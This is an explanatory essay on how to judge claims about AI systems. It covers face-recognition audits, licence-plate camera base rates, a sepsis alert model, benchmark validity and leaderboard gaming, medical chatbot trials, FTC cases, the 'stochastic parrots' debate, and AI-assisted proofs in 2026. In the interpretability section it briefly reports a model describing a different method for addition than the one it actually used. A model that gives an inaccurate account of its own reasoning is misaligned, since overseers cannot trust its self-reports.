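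Worse photographs from the African parliaments can't be the main cause of the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the 437 South African pictures, which were of good quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women in these pictures and nobody else. The researchers could not tell whether the products had trouble with skin colour itself or with facial features and styles that were rare in their training pictures.

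All three companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and all three did better, especially on darker-skinned women. Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first audit had not named, and found that Amazon misclassified 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women and Kairos 22.5 percent. The comparison suggests that publicly naming companies makes them act, but nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The three named companies could also have tuned their products to photographs like those in the audit. The audit covered only the labelling of faces as male or female. In 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-matching algorithms and found that many falsely matched African-American and Asian faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones.

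IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5 percent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17 percent. IBM had counted only the results in which its software was more than 99 percent confident. A customer who used every result would have seen an error rate much closer to 17 percent, so the dispute was about which figure reflects how people use the product.

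In June 2020, during the protests over racial justice, IBM left the face-recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until Congress passed a law. The audits had given campaigners numbers to cite, but the protests were probably the more immediate cause. IBM's effort to fix the bias also created a new problem, because the company gathered Flickr photographs of people who had not agreed to appear in a face-recognition dataset.

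### Why most alerts can be wrong when most readings are right

Flock Safety sells cameras that read licence plates and alert the police when a plate matches a "hotlist" of wanted vehicles. The Roseville Police Department in California reported that 1,011 of its 1,427 alerts about stolen or felony vehicles, or 71 percent, were misreads. *Flock Cameras Got the Wrong License Plate 71% of the Time* (Dellinger, 2026) dates the alerts to 2023 and 2024. The headline is wrong, because 71 percent is the share of these alerts that were misreads, not the share of all plates the cameras misread.

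The difference comes from the base rate, meaning how common wanted vehicles are among all the cars that pass. Let *m* be the share of plates the software misreads, *h* the share of misreads that happen to match the hotlist, and *w* the share of correctly read plates that belong to wanted vehicles. Then:

share of alerts that are wrong = *mh* / (*mh* + (1 − *m*)*w*)

The department's figures do not include the total number of plates read. Suppose the cameras read 10 million plates and misread 4 percent of them, in line with Flock's claim of more than 96 percent accuracy in good conditions. There would have been 400,000 misreads, of which 1,011 matched the hotlist, or about one in 400. Of the 9.6 million plates read correctly, 416 belonged to wanted vehicles, or about one in 23,000. Wanted vehicles are so rare that this small share of misreads accounted for 71 percent of the 1,427 alerts. Even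 if the cameras had read only one million plates, only about one reading in a thousand would have caused a false alert.

Under the same assumptions, a better camera that halved the misread rate to 2 percent would still leave about 54 percent of alerts wrong.

People also overstate the harm that a system's errors cause. Hughes (2026), in *Auto Journalists Harassed By Cops Just A Result Of Flock Cameras*, noted that Flock scans 20 billion vehicles a month, so even 99 percent accuracy means 200 million mistakes. That is correct, but nearly all of those mistakes match nothing on a hotlist, so police don't pursue anyone because of them.

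The chance that an alert is correct matters more to officers and the drivers they stop than the cameras' overall accuracy, and in Roseville that chance was less than one in three. The department says that none of its misreads led to a stop or arrest, because a dispatcher compares the photograph with the hotlist and an officer must then check the physical plate. Other departments have been less careful. The Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm, lists people whom the police stopped or arrested after plate-reader errors. In June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, tracked a motoring journalist for days because of a misread plate, then detained him and his wife in a shop's car park. Dellinger also describes a family in Arkansas whom officers held at gunpoint after a misread.

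Flock told Dellinger that Roseville had used older cameras and mounted them higher and further from the road than the company recommends. It also said performance there had improved a lot, which the department reportedly disputes. Flock's point about the installation is fair, but customers do install cameras imperfectly, so a police department can learn little about its own results from a figure for optimal conditions. Police also accept some false alerts by choice. According to an explanation quoted in *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026), police like to receive an alert when only some of the characters match, because they may know only part of a plate.

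Cameras that read every plate correctly would still lead to wrongful stops. The Los Angeles police made more than 210.5 million plate readings in August and September 2025. According to 404 Media's *LAPD regularly pulled over innocent people*, the department's inspector general found 161 alerts in which officers confirmed that the camera had read the plate correctly but the vehicle was not stolen. The 71 percent figure also leaves out wanted vehicles that the cameras missed, another complaint in Roseville according to Jalopnik's *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*.

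### A hospital warning system, tested twice

Hospitals have the same problem with alarms for rare conditions. Epic Systems supplies many American hospitals with their record-keeping software. In 2018 it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. It released a second version in 2022.

Researchers usually judge a model that predicts sepsis by its area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. It is 0.5 for a model that guesses and 1 for a perfect model.

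| Version | Epic's figures | Outside researchers' figures |
|---|---|---|
| First (2018) | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.63 in a 2021 study; 0.65 to 0.84 at four health systems in a 2026 study |
| Second (2022) | 0.83 to 0.86 | 0.82 to 0.92 at the same four health systems |

The 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, covered 27,697 patients in Michigan. The model missed two-thirds of those with sepsis (Jercich, *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*). Epic disputed the study. One of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, whereas the Michigan team used patients' clinical condition (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*). The first version of the model also based its predictions partly on antibiotic prescriptions. Doctors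 often prescribe antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so the model could get credit for a warning that came after the doctor had noticed.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version on 227,091 hospital visits. It did better than the first version at every site, and this time the outside results broadly agreed with Epic's. It still worked reasonably well when the researchers counted only warnings that came before doctors had ordered antibiotics or the relevant tests.

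The alerts were still mostly false. Only 3.3 percent of the visits involved sepsis. When the researchers set the alarm to catch 60 percent of cases, between 74 and 87 percent of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop it in the next 12 hours. A false sepsis alert does much less harm than a false arrest, usually taking up a few minutes of a nurse's time, but staff who receive many false alerts may start to ignore all alerts.

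Each health system had adjusted the model to its own past patients before using it, so the study can't show how well the model works without that step. The researchers followed Epic's advice to leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30 percent of the sepsis cases at Michigan. The researchers also didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

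### What a benchmark measures

Language models have many uses, so developers report their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability it is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the term for tests of things they can't observe directly, such as personality.

Raji and Bender, with Amandalynne Paullada, Emily Denton and Hanna, brought this criticism to AI in their 2021 paper *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the world. The paper argued that researchers treated a few benchmarks, such as ImageNet for pictures and GLUE for language, as if they measured general vision or general language understanding. Any finite benchmark reflects what somebody chose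 to include, so a high score supports a claim about the tasks in it, not about a general ability. The authors wanted benchmarks with narrower purposes.

For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences to see how widespread the problem was. They examined how each benchmark connects the ability it is supposed to measure, the task it sets and the way it scores answers. GSM8K, for example, is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning by setting school word problems and checking whether the final number matches the correct answer. A score supports a claim about reasoning only as far as the problems require that reasoning and a correct final number shows that the model used it.

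They found weaknesses in almost every paper. Most authors defined what they were measuring, but 48 percent of the definitions concerned concepts with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 percent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what its authors said it did.

Only 16 percent used statistics to compare models. If one model gets 80 percent on a 200-question test and another gets 84 percent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.84 × 0.16/200), or about 3.8 percentage points. The 4-point gap could easily be luck, yet a company could use it to claim that its model is the new leader.

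Bean and colleagues judged GSM8K generally valid for school mathematics and objected mainly when people treated its scores as a measure of logical reasoning in general. Those scores had also probably risen partly because the questions were in the models' training data, since models did noticeably worse on new questions of the same kind. The review left out benchmarks that companies publish without peer review, which are some of the most influential, and pairs of reviewers who examined the same paper agreed only moderately well. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks more directly, based on the idea that scores on two tests of the same ability should agree more closely than scores on tests of different abilities.

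Companies can also influence a ranking by choosing which results to publish. Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can enter a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score adjusted for the strength of each opponent. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed two million of these contests and found that the Arena let a few large companies test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

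Choosing the best of many scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. Suppose 27 versions are equally good and chance shifts each score with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest score will be about 20 points above the true value.

The companies that appeared most often in the Arena also received the most data about what its users liked. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of this data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together got less than a third. When Singh and colleagues trained a model on Arena data, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. Many of these researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard and had complained to its organisers, and they disclose this in the paper. Ion Stoica, a co-founder of the Arena, told TechCrunch that the study was full of "inaccuracies" and "questionable analysis". But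 the effect of picking the best score follows from the statistics and doesn't depend on who did the study.

### Chatbots and medical decisions

Two recent medical studies seem to contradict each other. One is an Oxford trial led by Bean, who also led the benchmark review, and published in Nature Medicine in 2026 as *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek, from self-care to an ambulance. They randomly assigned some people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) and told the rest to use whatever they normally would.

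When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition 94.9 percent of the time and chose the right kind of care 56.3 percent of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right care in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the people without a chatbot. Many left out important details when describing the problem, and some did not recognise the right suggestion when the model offered it.

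Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, from October 2026, reports a study published in *Science* that compared Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system reached the right diagnosis 83 percent of the time, while physicians with reference materials did so 36 percent of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

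Both results can be right, because the studies tested different things. Microsoft's study tested how well a system chooses the next question and interprets the answer, and it compared the system with doctors, which many benchmarks don't do. But a simulated patient does not forget a symptom, panic or feel too embarrassed to mention something. The Oxford study tested what happens when ordinary people have to describe the problem and act on the advice. It assigned participants at random, so any difference can be attributed to the chatbot rather than to the kind of person who chooses to use one. But the participants were imagining an illness, and somebody in real pain might describe it better or worse.

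Microsoft's results therefore support the claim that AI could help doctors with difficult diagnoses, but not the claim that patients will make better decisions at home. A trial with real patients that measured their health afterwards would be better evidence on both claims.

### Whether old results apply to new systems

Flock's defence was that most of the misreads came from 2025 or earlier. AI developers can say something similar about almost any published test, because research takes months or years and the company usually has a better product by the time the results appear. The Oxford trial, published in 2026, tested models from 2024, which are far weaker than the current ones.

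Developers are right that many of the specific numbers are out of date. The *Gender Shades* error rates described products that the companies replaced within months, and nobody should quote them as facts about face analysis today. The same goes for the 0.63 that Michigan researchers found for Epic's first sepsis model, at least in hospitals that have changed to the second. But according to Wong and colleagues, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first model in August 2025, so the old result was still relevant to their patients.

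Other findings do not depend on how good the model was. Predictions of rare events are mostly false alarms unless the error rate is extremely low, and choosing the best of 27 scores exaggerates quality for strong models as well as weak ones. An average still hides a badly served group. It is harder to judge whether the Oxford result depends on the model. The models already named the right condition 95 percent of the time when the researchers asked them directly, so more medical knowledge could hardly have closed the gap. Newer models may close it by asking confused patients better questions, but only another trial with people would show whether they do.

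*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* argues that deployed AI systems often do not work, a general claim that has held up less well than the paper's taxonomy. The paper's cases end in 2021, before ChatGPT, and most involve narrow products that made predictions about people. They are good evidence about such products, which governments and employers still buy, but not about what a language model can do in late 2026.

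Researchers can also test a company's claim that it has fixed a problem. Raji and Buolamwini could show that Microsoft's product had improved because they still had the photographs from the first audit and could use the new version. A developer who wants critics to stop citing an old study could give the researchers who ran it access to the new model and ask them to repeat the study.

### When a false claim is illegal

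In the United States, the FTC can act against a company that makes a misleading claim about a product. Raji and colleagues explain that the FTC does not have to show that the company meant to deceive anyone, or that anyone believed the claim. This makes the FTC useful for this kind of criticism, since a company's motives are much harder to prove than its system's error rate.

Several of the FTC's cases closely match the tests that researchers run:

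- DoNotPay called its service "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether it performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.
- Evolv sold AI scanners to schools with the promise that they would detect weapons and ignore harmless objects. According to the FTC's 2024 complaint, they missed some knives and set off alarms for ordinary school items. The settlement let some schools cancel their contracts.
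- IntelliVision said that its face-recognition software had no gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged, also in 2024, that the company had no evidence for this. Six years after *Gender Shades*, a vendor could no longer assume that nobody would check.

The companies settled for small sums, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. They are also minor firms compared with OpenAI or Google. But the orders generally forbid a company to repeat such claims without reliable evidence, which puts the cost of testing on the seller.

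These cases continued after the change of government in 2025, and the FTC, by then led by Republicans, settled with Workado that April. In December, however, it cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. The Rytr case had been based on what users might do with the tool, while the Workado case concerned a number in an advertisement.

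## Do language models understand? The argument and the record since 2021

It is much harder to check whether a language model understands what people write than to check an accuracy figure with suitable test cases, because people disagree about what would count as understanding. The best-known argument that language models do not understand comes from Bender and Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University. Their 2020 paper, *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, the argument grew out of a long Twitter dispute in 2018, and the paper won an award at the conference where they presented it.

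### The argument from form

Bender and Koller define their terms narrowly. Form is anything observable in language, such as marks on a page. A communicative intent is what a speaker wants to get across, and it concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants opened. If *E* is the set of expressions and *I* the set of intents, meaning is a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which a speaker can use *e* to convey *i*. To understand is to work out *i* from *e*. A language model, in their sense, is a system trained only to predict strings of text.

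The argument then has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Meaning links expressions to things outside language.
2. A language model sees only expressions during training.
3. Expressions alone do not contain enough information to recover what they are linked to.
4. Therefore a language model cannot learn meaning, and more text would not help.

Most of this argument follows from the definitions, but the claim that expressions alone contain too little information needs support. Bender and Koller defend that claim with a thought experiment.

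Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it notices which words occur together and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented and asks for B's opinion, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so it sends that. A is satisfied because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus fails because a useful answer requires connecting words with real objects.

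Programming code shows the same point more clearly. A model could be trained on all the Java programs shared online without ever being shown what any of them does when it runs. We would not expect it to work out a program's output, because its training data leave out that information.

Bender and Koller also tested GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Its advice about the bear included punching the animal and running to the store. It completed "Three plus five equals" with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They argued that this sum was beyond "any pure LM", meaning any model trained only on text prediction. Brown and colleagues had shown this was wrong before Bender and Koller presented their paper, reporting in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* in May 2020 that GPT-3, which OpenAI had also trained only to predict text, correctly answered every two-digit addition in their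 test when given a few examples.

The argument is also hard to test. Bender and Koller considered translation models that learn from separate texts in two languages, without any translated pairs. They wrote that if these models became as accurate as ordinary translation models, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. This reply is consistent, but one could give it for any task that a model masters, and then no performance could count as evidence of understanding.

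### What the "Stochastic Parrots" paper argued

In March 2021, Bender, Gebru and colleagues published *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper that Google had told Gebru to retract, with Mitchell listed as "Shmargaret Shmitchell". The paper restates the argument from form in a few paragraphs, but most of it is about other problems with large language models. The argument from form and the arguments about those other problems don't depend on each other.

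"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asks who bears the burdens of large language models and who benefits. It cites figures for energy and emissions, and points out that floods and rising seas threaten people in Sudan and the Maldives, while developers build the largest models for English and not for Sudanese Arabic or Dhivehi. High computing bills also keep most researchers out of the field.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argued that a larger dataset is not necessarily more representative. OpenAI took GPT-2's training data from pages linked on Reddit, where a 2016 survey found that 67 percent of American users were men and 64 percent were between 18 and 29. Filtering can narrow the selection further. The makers of one large dataset removed every page containing any of about 400 listed words, mostly related to sex, which probably also removed many conversations among LGBTQ people.

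"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) uses the term "documentation debt" for the problem developers create when they gather data without recording what is in it, until the collection is too large to document. The paper recommends budgeting for documentation at the start and collecting only as much text as that budget covers.

They also thought researchers were wasting effort on getting large models to score well on tests of understanding. For instance, BERT, a Google language model, had done remarkably well on a test of argument comprehension, but its score fell to chance when other researchers changed the test so that particular words no longer gave away the answer.

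"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also argues that fluent text can mislead readers, who automatically imagine that somebody meant it, even when a program produced it. The paper defines a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, "according to probabilistic information about how they combine" but "without any reference ...". It calls such a system a stochastic parrot, "stochastic" meaning governed by chance.

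Fluent text from a language model can do harm because no one is accountable for its truth. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a machine translation turned his "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them". "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) raises the concern that longer and smoother translations would make such errors even harder to notice. It also predicts that extremists would use language models to fill message boards with fake recruits.

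### Four claims that people run together

Admirers and opponents of the paper often treat it as a general verdict against language models. This confuses four claims: that the models do not understand, that they are unreliable, that they cannot produce new results, and that they are not useful. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* accuses the critic Tyler Austin Harper of this confusion. Harper wrote in The Atlantic that language models will never understand anything, and seemed to think this also refuted predictions that AI would transform the world.

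The original authors were more careful. Bender and Koller called what models learn from text "very useful in applications". Bender and colleagues discussed how language models improve automatic captions for deaf people and asked how to keep that benefit while limiting the harm from synthetic text.

A system can lack understanding without having any of the other three faults. A pocket calculator is reliable and useful even though it does not understand numbers, and natural selection produced the eye without understanding anything.

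To argue that a model cannot do a task because it does not understand, a critic needs the premise that the task requires understanding. Bender and Koller relied on such a premise when they wrote that helping A with the bear requires connecting words to real things. If a system later succeeds at the task, the critic has to accept either that the system understands or that the task never required understanding. Most critics prefer the second option, but then they can no longer use the lack of understanding to predict what a model will fail at.

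### Text about the world, and training beyond text

One reply to the argument from form is that text carries a lot of information about the world. People write that Dallas is in Texas because it is, and a model that tracks such facts will predict their sentences better than one that does not. Bender and Koller accept that what the octopus learns reflects the world of A and B. They deny that this is enough for understanding, since the octopus could know everything about how "coconut" relates to other words and still be unable to pick out a coconut.

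Sam Altman replied in a tweet, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u," which Horgan (2026) quotes in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*. Bender and Koller had already answered this claim with research on children. Dutch-speaking children who watch German television do not learn German from it. In another study, infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds when a person interacted with them, but not when they were played a recording. This is good evidence that children do not learn language from form alone, but it leaves open whether another kind of learner could, especially one trained on far more text than any child hears.

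A stronger reply is that models are now trained on problems with checkable answers after they learn to predict text. A coding agent, for instance, can run a program and receive the output, which the imaginary Java model could not do. Many models also learn from pictures paired with words. Bender and Koller excluded such systems from their argument in 2020. They wrote that a model trained on additional information of this kind might learn some aspects of meaning, and they accepted that even collections of code contain some of this information, because programmers include tests that pair inputs with expected outputs. So the argument from form, even if it is sound, does not apply to the chatbots and agents that companies sell in 2026. Anyone who denies that these systems understand language needs a different argument, though this does not show that the systems do understand it.

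### What researchers find inside the models

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computations directly. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. They found internal activity that represented Texas, which the question did not mention. When they replaced this activity with the pattern for California, the model answered Sacramento instead of Austin. This showed that the model used the intermediate step and did not rely only on a memorised association between "Dallas" and "Austin".

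In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three models trained to predict text. They found that each model represents a number roughly as a point on a spiral and adds two numbers by combining their rotations, a bit like moving the hand of a clock. This bears directly on the "three plus five" example, because the models had learned a procedure for addition from text alone.

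Other findings favour the sceptics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions well, but when the researchers trained it further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity that changed from one sample to the next. The model had learned shortcuts that worked for orbits without learning the physics. A model's account of its own reasoning is also poor evidence about that reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude added two numbers by one method but, when they asked how, described the method taught in schools.

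These studies show that language models contain more than word sequences. They cannot settle whether the models understand in Bender and Koller's sense, since an internal pattern for Texas is not a communicative intent. They also cover only small parts of a few models. Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they were studying their employer's product.

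### New mathematics in 2026

Any current chatbot can explain how to build a catapult, but a critic can reply that the instructions were in its training text. An unsolved mathematical problem is a better test of understanding because nobody had written down the answer. Mathematicians can also check a proof without trusting the AI company. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a small program verifies that each step follows from the previous ones, though people still have to make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem.

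AI systems helped to settle several famous problems in the autumn of 2026, and all the results in the table have Lean proofs.

| Result | Month | Who produced it | How well people understand the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can "blow up" under a smooth outside force | September | AI agents directed by OpenAI's mathematicians | Mathematicians said at first that it taught them little |
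| The Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | October | OpenAI's AI; Anthropic published its own proof | Researchers wrote simpler versions within days |
| The Euler equations can blow up with no outside force | November | Levent Alpöge, Tristan Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu, with heavy AI assistance | They wrote a readable proof |
| The Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force | November | Alpöge and Buckmaster, with heavy AI assistance | The strategy is clear, but the paper needs rewriting |
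| The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true | November | Alpöge, using an internal AI model | The proof exists only in Lean, and work on understanding it has begun |

The November entries follow the mathematician Terence Tao's account in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In a blow-up, the equations produce infinite speeds in a finite time. Whether this can happen had been one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each worth $1 million.

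The Exponential Time Hypothesis concerned a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle gives a list of conditions on *n* variables, each of which can be true or false, and asks whether some choice of values satisfies them all. There are 2ⁿ possible choices. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that no algorithm can do fundamentally better than this, so that for some constant *c* > 0 every algorithm needs time 2^(*cn*). The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow describes OpenAI's algorithm in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Leaving out minor factors, it takes time

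2^O(*n* · log log *n* / √log *n*)

The fraction log log *n* / √log *n* shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, so the exponent eventually falls below *cn* for every positive *c*, and the hypothesis is false.

However, the fraction shrinks very slowly, and with a million variables it is still about 0.97 (using base-2 logarithms). Fortnow expects that the algorithm will never outperform the software that engineers already use for such puzzles. The result is new and has great theoretical importance but no practical use, which is another reason to judge novelty and usefulness separately.

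The claim that language models cannot produce new results is therefore false. People chose the problems and directed the agents, so a defender of the claim could argue that people did the real work. But Anthropic reported in October that one of its models had found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm with no human input.

A random generator would take far too long to find a proof, even with a checker to throw out the failures. Suppose a proof needs 200 steps, each with ten plausible continuations of which only one works. There are then 10²⁰⁰ sequences to try. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on Navier–Stokes, and if each had made a billion attempts per second, together they would have tried about 3 × 10¹⁸. Their guesses must have been very well directed, so "haphazardly stitching together" is a bad description of these systems, whether or not they understand meaning.

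The models are also still unreliable. On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts solving 372 open problems. Fortnow (2026) noted in *Open No More* that the AI had solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given, so OpenAI must have tried more than 3,700. That success rate is excellent in mathematics, where a checker can separate good proofs from bad ones, but it would be useless in a job where nobody can tell which answers are right.

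A new proof doesn't automatically give people new understanding, either. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians had learned little from OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. Tao (2026) had worried about this five days before the announcement. He wrote that engineers can already simulate fluids well, so the problem was valuable mainly for the ideas people would develop while solving it, and a proof produced mostly by AI could take away that value. The simpler proofs about 3-SAT suggest that people can sometimes recover the ideas afterwards.

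### The dispute over credit

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result on 8 September. Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, released a related result at the same time. They showed that solutions to the Euler equations and some other equations can blow up under a smooth force. Tao (2026), in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible porous medium*, traces their work back to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. In a separate post, Tao (2026) wrote that "external events" had forced Buckmaster and Alpöge to publish far earlier than planned.

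Buckmaster had used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for some of this unpublished work. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy*, reports his claim that it influenced OpenAI's direction. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, reports that OpenAI denied any connection with other research. Live Science reported in September that the company also denied having seen the work and said that Buckmaster's recent prompts could not have influenced its model. Both sides have an interest in the dispute, since OpenAI and Anthropic are competitors.

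A Lean proof shows that a theorem is true, but not whose idea it was. The relevant evidence would be the agents' instructions, the dates on which OpenAI chose its approach, and a record of what went into the model's training, all of which OpenAI holds. The critics therefore have a case even though the theorem is proved. A company that sells research tools to mathematicians while competing with them should be able to show outsiders that it does not learn from their unpublished work.

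Many mathematicians share the concern. *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof* (Voss, 2026) reports that 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed an open letter on 11 September accusing AI laboratories of putting speed ahead of verification and attribution. But Buckmaster did not belittle OpenAI's result, though he has more reason than anyone to do so. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes him as calling it "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", a reference to the computer Deep Blue's defeat of the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

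### How critics have responded

In April 2026, before any of these proofs, Bender gave a talk in New Jersey based on *The AI Con*, which lists the idea that AI is about to do science for us among the industry's exaggerations. In a September column for MIT Technology Review, summarised in InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026), Gebru and Bender wrote that mathematicians had found OpenAI's results less novel than they first appeared. They also wrote that mathematics is a convenient subject for tuning a model because developers can check the answers.

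The remark about checkable answers is a good reason not to assume that progress in mathematics will carry over to law or nursing. But it also means that these models learn from something besides text, so the argument from form does not apply to them. The column came out before the October and November results, which make it much harder to argue that the novelty was exaggerated.

Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist at Radboud University, goes further than Bender. The *Critical AI* page on Guest's site, olivia.science, which lists talks from 2026, begins with Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that Charles Babbage's planned computer could not "originate" anything and could only do what people knew how to order it to do. The page also includes a statement that AI cannot produce "actual, qualitative academic work". Lovelace's remark does not fit these systems, because nobody knew how to order a computer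 to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations blow up. The statement about academic work is wrong if it refers to new results. It is easier to defend if academic work must include explaining a result to colleagues and taking responsibility for it, which is close to what the mathematicians complained about in September.

Bender, Gebru and Guest did not withdraw an earlier claim in any of these statements, but Fortnow did. In 2022 he wrote that machine learning seemed to fail at simple arithmetic, and that an AI able to fill in the details of his proofs was a long way off. Fortnow (2026), in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, quotes that passage and admits that he "failed to imagine" AI finding the proofs itself. Withdrawing the claim was easier for him because it was a forecast about abilities and he had no public campaign that depended on it, though the critics had also made forecasts, including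 the one about three plus five.

### What has held up from the 2021 paper

The warning about fluency has held up best, because it concerns readers and doesn't depend on what happens inside a model. A 2025 Rolling Stone article described how chatbots invent academic papers, which researchers then cite in real journals. Better models may make such errors less often, but readers who rarely find mistakes are also less likely to check for them.

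The argument about documentation looks stronger now than in 2021. Developers ignored the advice to collect only what they could describe, and outsiders now have trouble finding out whether a benchmark's questions or a mathematician's unpublished work were in the training data. The paper is also right that a large collection can still leave people out, although its Reddit and GPT-2 figures are out of date. Who bears the burden is still a fair question, and the answer depends on measurements the authors did not have.

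The paper was less accurate about what language models could become. It expressed doubt that larger models and higher scores would bring researchers any closer to general language understanding. The approach it criticised led to systems that prove theorems and write software, so that approach was not a dead end, though a different one might have worked as well for less money. The paper's evidence that models used shortcuts to score well on tests was sound for BERT, but people were wrong to keep applying it to later systems.

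The definition of a stochastic parrot is partly wrong for current models. They don't combine words "haphazardly", and they do more than recombine sequences they have seen. They may still work "without any reference to meaning" if meaning requires a communicative intent, but in that sense the phrase no longer helps anyone predict what a model can do.

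## How wording shifts responsibility from companies to software

A company can write about its software as though it were a person. Critics object that this makes products sound more capable than they are. They also worry that when a sentence presents the software as the one that acted, readers may overlook the responsibility of the people who built it, sold it and decided where to use it.

### Finding out who acted

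To check a statement for this problem, a reader first finds the grammatical agent, meaning whoever or whatever performs the verb, and then asks which person or company made the decision behind the event. The reader then rewrites the sentence with that person or company as the subject.

The linguist Dawson Petersen, in *The Effects of Anthropomorphic Linguistic Framing on the Online Sentence Processing*, quotes a typical example from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai: "Gemini can understand, explain and generate high-quality code". Gemini, Google's language model, is the subject of all three verbs. "Generate" is literal, because the program outputs code that anyone can run and test. "Understand" credits the program with a mental ability. "High-quality" is a judgement, but Pichai doesn't say whose. A rewritten version might be "Google trained Gemini to produce code and text about code,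 and Google thinks the code is good." Readers can now see that the company judging the code also sells the model, and they know whom to complain to if the code fails.

*From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, including Bender, 2024) sorts descriptions that make software sound human into four types. The sentences in the table are invented examples.

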